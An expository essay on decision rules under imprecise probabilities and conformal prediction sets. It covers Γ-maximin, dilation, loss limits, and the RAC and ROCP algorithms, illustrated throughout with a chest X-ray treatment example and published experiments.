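Randomising can also remove the conflict. If lotteries are available and the doctor scores them by expected loss under each diagnosis, testing is no longer the maximin choice. Instead, the doctor does nothing with probability 4/9 and gives antibiotics with probability 5/9, for an expected loss of 4.44 whether the patient is healthy or has pneumonia. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) prove that, for any finite problem with a closed, convex credal set, the randomised minimax choice is best under at least one distribution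 in the set. Here that distribution gives Normal a probability of 5/9. They also answer the complaint that minimax is too pessimistic by pointing out that its solution often coincides with the best choice under a "maximum entropy" distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Few people would call that choice pessimistic.

The argument for testing therefore holds only if the doctor rejects the lottery. If the set is right, the limit of 6 applies to each patient's actual outcome, while 4.44 is an average over the lottery's draws. A doctor who has to justify each patient's treatment can still prefer the limit.

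### Paying to avoid free information

The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against Γ-maximin on different grounds, by looking at decisions made in several steps. An agent with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information before it acts. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. If x is what the agent may learn, then

Σ P(x) min over a of E[ℓ(a, Y) | x] ≤ min over a of Σ P(x) E[ℓ(a, Y) | x].

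The left side is the expected loss if the agent sees the result first and then picks the best action for it. The right side is the expected loss if the agent must use one action for all results. The left side can't be larger, because an agent that sees the result first could still choose the same action each time.

This reassurance does not hold for Γ-maximin. Suppose the set is {Normal, Pneumonia}, and the doctor knows from hospital records that 70% of patients with this set have pneumonia and the rest are healthy. The expected loss is 7 for no action, 2.4 for antibiotics, 7.3 for quarantine and 3.9 for testing, so the doctor plans to give antibiotics.

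The laboratory then offers the result of a new blood marker for free. Nobody has studied how the marker relates to pneumonia. For all the doctor knows, everyone with a positive result has pneumonia or none of them do, and the same is true of a negative result. The 70% figure applies only to the two groups combined. Once the doctor reads the result, the probability of pneumonia for this patient could be anything from 0 to 1. Under Γ-maximin, the doctor then chooses testing, whichever result came back.

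The doctor can foresee that reading the result is certain to lead to testing, with an expected loss of 3.9 on present knowledge, while not reading it leads to antibiotics, with an expected loss of 2.4. A Γ-maximin doctor would therefore accept any added loss below 1.5 to avoid reading the result. Allowing randomised choices makes the problem worse, because the one made after reading the result has an expected loss of 4.44.

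Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities "dilation". It resembles the gap between marginal and conditional coverage because, in both cases, a figure for all patients may not hold for a smaller group.

Grünwald and Halpern give the simplest example of this pattern. An agent must predict a variable that equals 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing a signal whose relation to the variable is unknown. The minimax plan made before seeing the signal is to predict 1 regardless, which is wrong a third of the time. If the agent instead applies minimax after seeing the signal, it tosses a fair coin whichever signal it saw, and is wrong half the time.

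Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on drawing black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, the bet has an expected gain of 1. Afterwards, the chance of black could be anything, so the worst expected gain is −1 and a Γ-maximin agent declines. The agent would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected. Bradley and Steele point out that a sensible person would ignore a fact they found unhelpful.

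They trace the trouble to violating independence, the property that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. Suppose an agent ranks every option and prefers A to B, but reverses that preference once each is mixed with the same third option C. Then there is a decision in which the agent pays not to learn whether C has been ruled out. Any complete ranking that reverses preferences in this way therefore has the same fault as worst-case scoring.

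### Ways to keep the plan, and what they cost

Grünwald and Halpern reply that the agent has confused two different games. If an opponent fixes the distribution before the marker result is known, the best strategy is to give antibiotics whatever the result, and this remains best once the result is known. If the opponent chooses after seeing the result, testing is the best strategy from the start. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because the opponent receives it too.

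The clinic is closer to the game with the early choice, because the biology linking the marker to pneumonia doesn't change in response to the laboratory report. That favours antibiotics. But the doctor then has to prescribe them after seeing a positive result, even though their worst expected loss for this patient is 8 and testing would limit it to 6.

A written protocol could hold the doctor to the plan. Bradley and Steele insist that something like this is necessary, because an agent at the start can't choose what it will do later merely by intending to. They compare the agent to Odysseus, who would have liked to stay on board untied while he heard the sirens, but knew that he would jump. A hospital can bind its doctors more easily than a person acting alone can bind themselves. But the protocol binds the doctor even when applying the rule that produced the plan to this patient's evidence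 would lead to a different action.

Economists more often change the credal set. Epstein and Schneider prove that Γ-maximin preferences are consistent over time if and only if the set is "rectangular" and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every combination of a distribution for the signal with a distribution for the outcome given each signal, even when the parts come from different members. In the marker example, all positive patients are healthy under one member, and all negative patients are healthy under another. A rectangular set must therefore also include a distribution in which everyone is healthy, which contradicts the hospital's records.

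The enlarged set makes the doctor consistent by discarding the 70% figure. The doctor now chooses testing both before and after seeing the result, and so has no reason to avoid learning it. But if the records are right, the expected loss for each such patient is 3.9 instead of 2.4. Epstein and Schneider themselves say that dynamic consistency "may be limiting".

Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, questions the objection's assumption that the agent pictures the same sequence of choices and signals as the theorist who draws the decision tree. That assumption already restricts what the agent can believe at the start. An agent whose beliefs lie outside the permitted family does not think that it faces that tree. This is a fair answer for someone surprised by the marker, but it is less help to a doctor who knows that the result will arrive tomorrow and what either result will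 lead to.

Bradley and Steele would give up the demand for a complete ranking. They prove that maximality, extended to choices in several steps, never requires an agent to refuse free information, and they note that the same holds for E-admissibility. For any distribution in the credal set, the action with the highest expected utility after each possible result is still permitted. By Good's theorem, looking and then choosing these actions has at least as high an expected utility under that distribution as choosing without looking. Refusing to look may still be permissible, even if the agent has to pay to refuse. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

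Permitting the doctor to look at a marker result doesn't settle what to do afterwards, and adding a second criterion can again give the doctor a reason not to look. Levi's two-stage rule works well for {Normal, Pneumonia}, where it chooses antibiotics both before and after the marker result. But suppose the set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and records show that 80% of these patients have pneumonia. Antibiotics are best at first, with an expected loss of 1.4. After an unstudied marker result, antibiotics, quarantine and testing are all E-admissible, and the rule chooses testing because it has the smallest worst loss. Testing has an expected loss of 2.8 by the original figures, so a doctor who foresees this would accept up to 1.4 in extra loss to avoid looking.

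A different second criterion, keeping to the earlier plan as long as its next action is still E-admissible, avoids that outcome. If the plan was best under a distribution that gives every result some chance, each action in it is also best under the updated version of that distribution, so the condition always holds. The doctor can read the marker result and give antibiotics as planned, with no need to accept a loss to avoid seeing it. But this criterion makes the choice depend on history. A colleague who first meets the patient after the marker result, with the same loss table and the same range of probabilities, has no plan to keep and may order the test instead.

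## When is it right to assume the worst case inside the set?

When the prediction set is {Normal, Pneumonia}, maximin chooses to test, even though testing never has the lowest expected loss. This counts against maximin only if the doctor wants a low expected loss. A doctor might instead want a limit on the loss that holds for nine patients in ten. Assuming the worst case inside a 90% prediction set suits that aim, and recent theorems show in what sense it is optimal. But this method doesn't account for the tenth patient's loss, which can be a serious mistake if some losses are very large.

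### A loss limit that holds with probability 1 − α

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, starts with a single case in which the agent knows the probability of each outcome. The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. In terms of losses, it is the smallest number v for which

P(ℓ(a, Y) ≤ v | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

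The term comes from finance. An agent who is risk-averse in this sense picks the action with the smallest v.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability 0.85 and COVID-19 with probability 0.15, and α is 0.1. Antibiotics have no loss with probability 0.85, which is below 1 − α = 0.9, so their limit is 7. Testing has a limit of 3, so the risk-averse doctor orders the test. A doctor who minimises expected loss would give antibiotics, which have an expected loss of 1.05, against 2.85 for testing. If the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.9, the limit for antibiotics drops from 7 to 0, and the risk-averse doctor switches to antibiotics.

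Suppose a patient is either healthy or has pneumonia. If the probability that the patient is healthy is between 0.1 and 0.9, each action's 90% limit is its worst loss. Testing has the lowest worst loss, 6, so it is the best action over most of the range of probabilities. Levi's objection to options that are never optimal doesn't give this doctor a reason to reject testing, because testing is often optimal by the 90% limit the doctor uses.

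Choosing the action at random doesn't help either. To bring the limit below 6, the doctor would have to give a healthy patient at least a 90% chance of no action, and a patient with pneumonia at least a 90% chance of antibiotics or testing. Because the doctor can't tell the two patients apart, both would face the same probabilities, and no single set of probabilities meets both requirements.

### What coverage guarantees about the loss

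In practice the agent rarely knows these probabilities. It can still have a utility certificate, a lower bound on utility given for each case. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α over cases. In the X-ray table, utility is 10 minus the loss, so a certificate of 4 corresponds to an upper bound of 6 on the loss.

Any prediction set with coverage supplies such a promise. For a set S, let m(S) be the worst loss of the maximin action:

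m(S) = min over a of max over y in S of ℓ(a, y).

If P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α and the agent always takes the maximin action, then its loss is at most m(C(X)) with probability at least 1 − α.

This bound holds because the true outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the loss can't exceed the action's largest loss over the set, which is m(C(X)).

Simeone proves the lemma for a single case, using a set with conditional coverage. The same argument works with marginal coverage, which is how Kiyani and colleagues use it. A hospital whose sets have 90% coverage can then attach a loss limit to each patient's set. The limit is 0 for a set with one diagnosis, 3 for {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, and 6 for any set that contains Normal and something else. On average, at least 90% of patients will have a loss no greater than their limit.

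The proof works for any action, not only the maximin one. If a doctor always quarantines, the worst loss from quarantine across the outcomes in the set is a valid limit on the doctor's loss. Maximin picks the action with the lowest limit.

A limit on the loss can also hold when the set leaves out the true diagnosis. If a patient with the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19} turns out to have lung opacity, testing still has no loss. The loss would exceed the limit of 3 only if the patient were healthy, in which case it would be 6. The share of patients whose loss exceeds the limit can therefore be well below α.

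Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over all patients. The limit of 0 for {Normal} may therefore fail for more than a tenth of the patients who get that set, if the limits for other sets fail less often. If the sets have 90% coverage within each of several groups, such as age bands, the same proof shows that the limit holds for 90% of patients in each group.

### Maximin when coverage is all the agent knows

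Kiyani and colleagues prove that maximin is minimax-optimal, meaning that no other policy using the same sets has a better worst-case score. They treat the problem as a game. The agent fixes a policy, which assigns an action to every set. An opponent then picks any joint distribution of images and diagnoses under which the sets have marginal coverage of 1 − α. The policy's score is the lowest average loss limit that is valid under that distribution.

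The first half of the proof shows that no policy can have a worst-case score below the largest value of m(C(x)) over all images. For any policy and any image x with a non-empty set C(x), the opponent can give every patient that image and the diagnosis in C(x) that is worst for the policy's action. The set then always contains the diagnosis, so the coverage requirement holds. Every patient has the same loss, which is at least m(C(x)), and no limit below that loss is valid. The worst-case score is therefore at least m(C(x)), and since the opponent can do this with any such image, the bound follows.

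The second half shows that maximin reaches this number. By the lemma, m(C(X)) is a valid limit for maximin under every distribution the opponent may pick, and the average of m(C(X)) can't exceed its largest value.

Kiyani and colleagues state the theorem for α below 0.5, but their proof never uses that condition. The first half of the proof needs only α below 1, so that a limit must hold with positive probability. If every patient in the population has the same loss, the limit must then hold for everyone. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) prove a more general theorem for every α between 0 and 1.

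The condition would matter if the agent could randomise. At α = 0.5, a doctor facing {Normal, Pneumonia} could toss a fair coin to choose between no action and antibiotics. Whichever diagnosis is true, the loss would be 0 with probability one half, which is better than the limit of 6 for testing. Kiyani and colleagues consider only policies without randomisation.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because the best possible score depends only on the image with the worst set. In the X-ray example, that score is 6 if any image has a set containing both Normal and another diagnosis. A doctor who ignores the sets and tests everybody also never has a loss above 6, so that policy is minimax-optimal too, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer maximin to it.

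Maximin and testing everybody differ under a stricter requirement. Suppose the hospital must publish a loss limit for each set in advance, and the limits must hold under every distribution with the required coverage. The opponent can concentrate the whole population on any one set, so each set's limit must be at least the chosen action's worst loss inside that set. Maximin makes each limit as low as possible. Testing everybody raises the limit for {Normal} from 0 to 6 and the limit for {Pneumonia} from 0 to 3.

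All of this assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome. That is true when the outcome is what the patient had when the X-ray was taken, but not when it is whether the patient recovers. For recovery, the doctor needs a separate prediction set for each treatment. Suppose there are two treatments, each with 90% sets, and the doctor picks the one with the better worst case. A set that wrongly omits a bad outcome makes its treatment look safer than it is, so the doctor may tend to choose treatments whose sets are wrong. The miss rate for the chosen treatment can then reach 20%. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage of the outcome under the treatment that the maximin rule selects. With that requirement, the loss limit and the minimax theorem still hold.

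### Writing the best policy as maximin over a set

An agent who knew the full distribution of images and diagnoses could search directly, without prediction sets, for the policy and loss limits with the lowest average limit, subject to the limits holding for a share 1 − α of patients. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this agent would do just as well using prediction sets, because the best policy can always be written as maximin over suitable sets with marginal coverage.

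Suppose the best policy takes action a(x) and promises a loss of at most v(x). Let

C(x) = {y : ℓ(a(x), y) ≤ v(x)}.

This set contains the true outcome exactly when the promise holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. The worst loss of a(x) inside the set is at most v(x), so the limit from maximin over the set is no higher than v(x). (If the set is empty for some x, one can add an outcome for which some action has the lowest loss in the table.) Conversely, by the lemma, any sets with this coverage yield a policy with valid limits. So the best average limit is the same with or without the sets.

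In Simeone's single-case version, the value at risk of a fixed action equals the lowest worst-case loss over all sets with probability at least 1 − α. The agent can therefore find the best risk-averse action by choosing the action and the set together.

For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.86 for Pneumonia, 0.09 for Normal and 0.05 for COVID-19, and α is 0.1. Adding the most likely diagnoses first gives {Pneumonia, Normal}, for which testing has a limit of 6. But {Pneumonia, COVID-19} also has a probability above 0.9, and its limit is 3. The construction above starts from testing and a limit of 3, and gives {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}. It leaves out Normal, although Normal is more likely than COVID-19, because testing has its highest loss for healthy patients. It includes Lung Opacity, which has zero probability here, because testing has no loss for it.

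A set built without the loss table can therefore give a needlessly high limit. The theorem shows that good sets exist, but it is less help in finding them, because the construction requires already knowing the best policy. The coverage requirement keeps the result from being trivial. Without it, one could encode any policy in single-diagnosis sets, for instance by writing {Lung Opacity} for every patient who should have a test.

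The equivalence also depends on averaging over all patients. According to *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026), only one direction is still true if the limit must hold separately among the patients who receive each treatment.

Minimising the average limit can also mean neglecting the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Suppose the X-ray settles the diagnosis for 95% of patients, and the other 5% are equally likely to be healthy or to have pneumonia. With α = 0.1, the hospital can promise every patient a loss of 0 and send the unclear 5% home. The promise fails for at most 5% of patients, and no average limit can be lower than 0, so the policy is optimal by this standard. Under the single-case version, each unclear patient would get a test, with a limit of 6.

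### Adding the cost of a miss

Wang and Dobriban keep the usual aim of a low expected loss and ask how large it could be. They use the coverage reading, so up to α of the probability may lie outside the prediction set S. Let in(a) be the largest loss of action a over the diagnoses in S, and out(a) its largest loss over the others. The highest expected loss of a is then

in(a) + α × max(out(a) − in(a), 0).

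To derive this, let q be the probability that the diagnosis is in S. The expected loss is at most

q × in(a) + (1 − q) × out(a),

because no diagnosis inside S has a loss above in(a) and none outside has a loss above out(a). This bound is a straight line in q, and q lies between 1 − α and 1, so it is largest at one of the two ends. At q = 1 it equals in(a). At q = 1 − α it equals in(a) + α(out(a) − in(a)). The larger of these is the formula. Some distribution in the credal set reaches it, by putting all the probability inside S on the worst diagnosis there and, if out(a) is larger than in(a), putting α on the worst diagnosis outside. If S contains every diagnosis, there is nothing outside and the formula reduces to in(a).

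The formula gives the worst expected loss over a credal set, so an agent who minimises it is using Γ-maximin with the coverage reading. At α = 0, this rule becomes ordinary maximin. Wang and Dobriban prove that applying the rule to each prediction set gives the lowest possible worst-case expected loss over all populations in which the sets have 1 − α coverage at every image.

The maximin action is still the best choice, despite the extra term, if its worst loss inside the set is far enough below that of every other action. A gap larger than α times the amount by which the maximin action's worst loss outside the set exceeds its worst loss inside is enough. So maximin is also a good rule for a doctor who cares about expected loss, as long as misses are rare enough for the harm they cause.

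### A patient whose set is {Normal}

With the original losses, the worst-case expected loss for a patient with the set {Normal} is 10α for doing nothing and 6 for testing, so the doctor would prefer the test only if α were above 0.6. Wang and Dobriban's harsher table changes this comparison by assigning a loss of 100 to doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19.

| Action | Worst loss if Normal | Worst loss otherwise | Worst-case expected loss |
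|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 100α |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 70 | 8 + 62α |
| Quarantine | 8 | 70 | 8 + 62α |
| Further testing | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Maximin compares only the first column of losses, so it always selects no action. The expected-loss rule selects no action if α is below 0.06 and testing if α is above it. At 95% coverage, the expected loss is 5 for no action and 6 for testing, so the patient goes home. At 90% coverage, the expected loss of no action rises to 10, so the patient has a test.

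The doctor also switches to testing for {Pneumonia} and {COVID-19} as α rises. For {Pneumonia}, the switch is from antibiotics, once α exceeds about 0.045. For {COVID-19}, it is from quarantine, at about 0.03. Both rules select testing for the remaining 12 sets. So at 90% coverage, a doctor who uses the expected-loss rule with the harsher table tests every patient, and the X-ray model has no influence on the treatment. At 98% coverage, each of the three sets again leads to a different treatment.

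With the original losses, the corresponding switches are at 0.6 for {Pneumonia} and 0.5 for {COVID-19}, so the two rules agree on all 15 sets at any coverage level that a hospital would use. This explains why Wang and Dobriban, who applied both rules to the same conventional conformal sets, found almost no difference with the original losses and a clear difference with the harsher ones.

### What the loss limit leaves out

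Maximin has a reputation for excessive caution, but it is cautious only about the outcomes in the set. Suppose the hospital could also phone the patient the next day, at a loss of 0.1 for a healthy patient and 5 for a sick one. For the set {Normal}, maximin still selects no action, because 0 is less than 0.1. To save a tenth of a point on the healthy patients, the doctor accepts a loss of 100 instead of 5 on the sick ones, who may be one patient in ten. The decision would be the same if the loss were a million. Value at risk has this defect by definition, since it depends only on the limit that holds with probability 1 − α. (Conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases, is one way to take their size into account.)

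Some decision makers do care mainly about the limit. A hospital's contract may allow no more than 10% of patients to wait longer than a promised time, with the same penalty for every breach. Others can't say how bad the outcomes outside the set might be. A prediction set for next month's demand for ventilators, for example, may exclude arbitrarily high values. If the loss grows without limit as demand rises, the worst loss outside the set is infinite for every action, so Wang and Dobriban's formula can't rank the actions. Their theory assumes a finite maximum loss. The maximin rule still works because it uses only the losses inside the set.

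The expected-loss rule can also be too cautious, because it allows all of α to fall on the worst excluded diagnosis, however rare. Suppose the hospital adds to its list a condition that affects one patient in a million and has a loss of 1,000 if untreated. If testing has a loss of at most 6 for this condition, a patient with the set {Normal} would have a test whenever α exceeds 0.006. Even with a 99% set, no one would be sent home. The doctor knows that the condition is far rarer than one in a hundred, but the formula doesn't use that knowledge. The remedy is to restrict the credal set to distributions that keep the condition's probability below a cap, and apply Γ-maximin to this smaller set.

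### What the real coverage supports

Marginal coverage is enough to prove the limit on loss, but the expected-loss formula requires 1 − α coverage for each image, which real prediction sets can't guarantee.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 600 of them with the set {Normal}, and its sets miss the diagnosis for exactly 5%, or 50 patients. With the harsher table and α = 0.05, the hospital sends all 600 home under the expected-loss rule. But all 50 misses could be pneumonia patients among those 600. The total loss would then be 5,000 for doing nothing and 3,450 for testing all 600. Testing would be better with as few as 35 such misses.

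The error can also go the other way. If the sets miss 100 patients, the rule with α = 0.1 has the doctor test all 600. If only 6 of the 600 have pneumonia, perhaps because the model is very good at recognising healthy lungs, testing has a total loss of 3,582, compared with 600 for doing nothing.

Marginal coverage does support a weaker statement about expected loss. Under any policy, a patient whose diagnosis is in the set has a loss of at most in(a). If the diagnosis is outside the set, the loss can be higher by at most the excess, and this happens to at most a share α of patients. The average loss is therefore at most the average of in(a) over all patients plus α times the largest excess for any set. At 95% coverage, sending {Normal} patients home adds at most 0.05 × 100 = 5 points per patient to this bound, which matches the 5,000 points lost among 1,000 patients in the example.

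This bound applies to a whole policy, so a doctor can't use it to show that sending a particular patient home is safe. For that decision, the doctor needs to know what share of patients with the set {Normal} are sick. If the hospital has enough labelled cases with that set to estimate the share, the estimate is a better guide than α.

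## What set should be built when the decision is known in advance?

So far the doctor has taken the prediction set as given and looked for the best action. A hospital that knows its loss table can also build the sets to suit the decision. The number of diagnoses in a set is a poor measure of how well the set guides treatment, though many conformal methods aim for small sets on the view that a shorter list is more informative.

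### Why a smaller set can be worse

For the patient in the first example, the split conformal recipe gave {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. The maximin action is further testing, and the loss is at most 3 if the set is right. If the hospital adds Lung Opacity to this set, testing is still the maximin action and the limit is still 3, because testing has no loss for a patient with lung opacity. The addition raises the chance that the set is right from 0.85 to 0.96, according to the model's probabilities.

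Another patient has the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, so the doctor orders a test. If the hospital drops Pneumonia from the set, the maximin doctor sends the patient home. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is then 10 instead of 3. A method that minimises the number of labels would select the shorter set in both cases.

Raising the first patient's coverage without making the treatment worse also helps other patients. Marginal coverage is an average over patients, so a hospital that covers one patient's diagnosis with probability 0.96 can accept a higher miss rate for another patient whose treatment would be worse with extra coverage.

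### Attaching a cost to the set

The earlier *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) gives each possible set a cost and looks for sets with the lowest average cost that still have marginal coverage. In the simplest case, each label has its own cost, and the cost of a set is the sum of its labels' costs. This would suit a clinic that runs a separate confirmatory test for every diagnosis in the set.

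If the true probabilities p(y | x) are available, the best sets contain every label for which

p(y | x) / cost(y) ≥ t,

with the threshold t chosen to give the required coverage. The ratio measures how much coverage a label adds per unit of cost. A diagnosis with a probability of 0.10 and a cost of 1 therefore enters before one with a probability of 0.30 and a cost of 4. If all costs are equal, the rule gives the smallest sets. In practice the model's probabilities replace the true ones, and split conformal calibration of the ratio restores the coverage guarantee.

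Some losses don't add up in this way. A dermatologist may prefer a list of related diseases to a shorter list that mixes benign and malignant ones. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues handle such cases either by adding labels greedily, taking the loss of the whole set into account, or by adding a loss penalty to an ordinary conformal score. The hospital has to tune the penalty's weight on data, then calibrate on fresh cases to keep the coverage guarantee.

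For one photograph of a squamous cell carcinoma, the standard method listed nine conditions, some benign and some malignant, while the greedy method listed five, all from one malignant category. Across four image datasets, the new methods lowered the chosen losses, often by 60–75%. But the greedy method's sets were usually longer than the one in this example. On a cleaned version of the skin dataset with 49 conditions, 84% of them had ten or more members, compared with 72% for the standard method, though the greedy method's sets covered fewer categories.

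A penalty assigned to a set doesn't determine which action the doctor should take. The maximin loss limit m(S) could serve as the penalty, but then the amount a label adds would depend on the other labels in the set. Adding Pneumonia to {Lung Opacity} raises the limit from 0 to 3, while adding it to {Normal, COVID-19} leaves the limit at 6. Kiyani and colleagues point out that such a penalty lacks the structure the earlier algorithms rely on. Their own algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses the loss table directly.

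### The best limit at each level of coverage

According to the theorem in the previous section, the best risk-averse policy is maximin over suitable sets. RAC builds those sets. For one patient, it first finds the lowest limit on loss that the doctor can meet with probability t. For each action, it sorts the diagnoses by loss and adds up the model's probabilities, starting from the smallest loss, until the total reaches t. The loss for the last diagnosis counted is that action's limit. RAC keeps the action with the lowest limit, v(x, t), and puts in the set every diagnosis for which that action's loss is no higher than v(x, t).

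The first patient's model probabilities were 0.55 for Pneumonia, 0.30 for COVID-19, 0.11 for Lung Opacity and 0.04 for Normal. Antibiotics have no loss with probability 0.55. For higher coverage, their limit rises to 6 and then 7. Testing has a loss of at most 3 unless the patient is healthy, so it reaches a limit of 3 with probability 0.96. The best choices are:

| Required coverage t | Best action | Loss limit | Set |
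|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.55 | Antibiotics | 0 | {Pneumonia} |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.96 | Testing | 3 | {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity} |
| Above 0.96 | Testing | 6 | All four |

### One price for coverage

The hospital doesn't have to give each patient 90% coverage. It needs an average of at least 90%, and it wants the average loss limit to be as low as possible. RAC divides the coverage among patients with a single number β, which acts as a price. For each patient, it chooses the coverage t that minimises

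v(x, t) − βt.

A higher β gives coverage more weight, so the hospital accepts a higher loss limit to get more of it. For the first patient, moving from {Pneumonia} to the three-disease set adds 3 to the limit and 0.41 to the coverage. This is worthwhile if β is above 3/0.41, or about 7.3. Adding Normal raises the limit by another 3 but adds only 0.04 to the coverage, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 75.

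For a second patient, the model gives Normal 0.90, Pneumonia 0.06, COVID-19 0.03 and Lung Opacity 0.01. Doing nothing has a limit of 0 with probability 0.90. Any higher coverage requires a test, which raises the limit to 6. Because the test adds at most 0.10 to the coverage, it is worthwhile only if β is above 60. For any β between 7.3 and 60, the hospital tests the first patient but not the second.

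It is easy to see why one price for everyone is enough. Suppose β leads to coverages t(x) whose average is exactly 1 − α, and let s(x) be any other choice with at least that average. For every patient,

v(x, s(x)) − βs(x) ≥ v(x, t(x)) − βt(x),

because t(x) minimises this expression. Averaging over patients shows that the average limit under s exceeds the one under t by at least β times the difference in average coverage. That difference can't be negative, so no other choice has a lower average limit. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a suitable price exists when the features vary continuously. If many patients had exactly the same image, a small change in price could move all of them at once and overshoot the target.

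Raising β can remove a diagnosis from the set as well as add others. For a patient with probabilities of 0.32 for Normal, 0.28 for Pneumonia, 0.22 for COVID-19 and 0.18 for Lung Opacity, the set is {Normal} when β is below about 8.3. Between 8.3 and 9.4 it is {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, and above 9.4 it contains all four. Normal drops out when the doctor switches from sending the patient home to ordering a test. An ordinary conformal method can't produce this sequence because it compares each label's score with a cutoff, and loosening the cutoff can only add labels.

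### Calibrating the price

The calculations above assume the model's probabilities are correct. RAC uses held-out cases to choose a trade-off weight that gives valid coverage even if those probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the hospital again has 19 held-out X-rays and wants 90% coverage. Counting the new patient, at least 18 of the 20 sets should contain the true diagnosis. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so RAC tries each of the four possible diagnoses in turn. It treats the candidate as the true diagnosis and finds the lowest price at which at least 18 of the 20 sets are right. If the patient's set at that price contains the candidate, RAC includes it in the final set.

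For the first patient, suppose that 17 of the 19 held-out sets are right at a price of 9, fewer are right at any lower price, and the count first reaches 18 at a price of 14. At a price of 9, the patient's set contains Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity. With any of these as the candidate, the patient's set also counts as right and brings the total to the required 18, so all three enter the final set. With Normal as the candidate, the total stays at 17. At a price of 14, the held-out sets reach 18 on their own, but the patient's set still lacks Normal, so RAC leaves it out. The doctor applies maximin to the final set and orders a test, with a loss limit of 3.

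The guarantee follows from exchangeability, as in the split conformal recipe, because when the candidate is the true diagnosis, RAC's fitted parameter depends on all 20 cases but not on their order. The argument holds even though RAC's sets sometimes lose members as this parameter increases.

### What ROCP changes

RAC pays no attention to how bad a miss could be. Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), the algorithm of Wang and Dobriban, keeps the price and the calibration step but changes what each patient's coverage is worth. For an action a and coverage t, let Q(a, t) be the loss limit that a reaches with probability t, and let M(a) be its largest loss in the table. ROCP chooses the action with the smallest value of

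t × Q(a, t) + (1 − t) × M(a).

The second term charges the action for its worst possible outcome in the share of cases that the set may miss.

For the second patient, doing nothing at 0.90 coverage has a value of 0.10 × 10 = 1 with the original losses, while testing at full coverage has a value of 6. ROCP, like RAC, can therefore recommend doing nothing. With Wang and Dobriban's harsher loss table, the largest loss from doing nothing is 100, so the value of doing nothing rises to 10. ROCP then recommends a test at every price. RAC's calculation doesn't change, because doing nothing still has no loss with probability 0.90.

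After calibration, ROCP chooses the final action with the formula from the previous section, which adds α times the excess loss outside the set. This step is less well justified than the design of the sets, because it assumes a miss rate of at most α even for a difficult image whose set may have been designed for only 60% coverage. Wang and Dobriban also say it is generally hard to establish how close the algorithm comes to the lowest possible worst-case expected loss.

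### RAC on chest X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the chest X-ray database with the four actions and the original table. They used 70% of the images to fine-tune an image classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared RAC with best response, which takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the model's probabilities. To make the comparison fair, they first recalibrated those probabilities for this decision. They also compared RAC with the maximin rule applied to three kinds of conformal set, one of which used a greedy score based on the work of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues.

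RAC gave the best average guarantee at every α, and its average utility was higher than the other set-based methods'. Best response had the highest average utility, but it took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC at α = 0.02 took no action for less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below best response's.

The 60% figure reflects the model as well as the decision rule. With this loss table, doing nothing can have the lowest expected loss only if the probability of Normal is above one half. So for most COVID-19 images, the recalibrated model gave Normal more probability than the three diseases combined. Best response then chose to do nothing because that keeps the average loss low over all patients with similar images, including the healthy ones. A better model would lead to fewer of these errors under either rule.

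The 5% figure may understate how much caution increases the average loss. It is a percentage of utility, and zero utility in this table means a loss of 10, the worst possible result. If best response had an average utility of 9, a 5% drop would leave 8.55. The average loss would rise from 1 to 1.45, an increase of 45%. A hospital should therefore compare average losses, along with the number of sick patients sent home.

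The second experiment used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. Maximin therefore recommends a film if every rating in the set is above 3 and rejects it if the set contains a 1 or a 2. Best response again had the highest average utility but often recommended films that the user rated 1 or 2. RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer of these errors and kept 85% of best response's average utility gain over recommending nothing. If these utilities are accurate, the average user is better off with best response. RAC could be the better choice if bad recommendations hurt users sufficiently more than these utilities reflect.

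A published version of the same work also plots how RAC's utilities are spread over patients. Kiyani and colleagues find that lowering α leads to fewer very bad results but also fewer perfect ones, because the doctor takes the cautious action more often. They suggest that practitioners use such plots to choose α. The hospital should make the plots with different cases from those used for the final calibration, because choosing α after seeing the calibration results can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

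### When severe errors cost ten times more

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with ROCP, averaging over 20 random splits of the data. With the original losses, ROCP and RAC had similar worst-case expected losses at every α. ROCP had a slightly higher actual average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes, which are choices of the worst action for a patient with a serious diagnosis. Best response had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes.

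With the harsher table, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while ROCP's stayed stable and close to best response's. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes. On ordinary conformal sets, ROCP's action rule gave lower losses than maximin for every α of at least 0.05.

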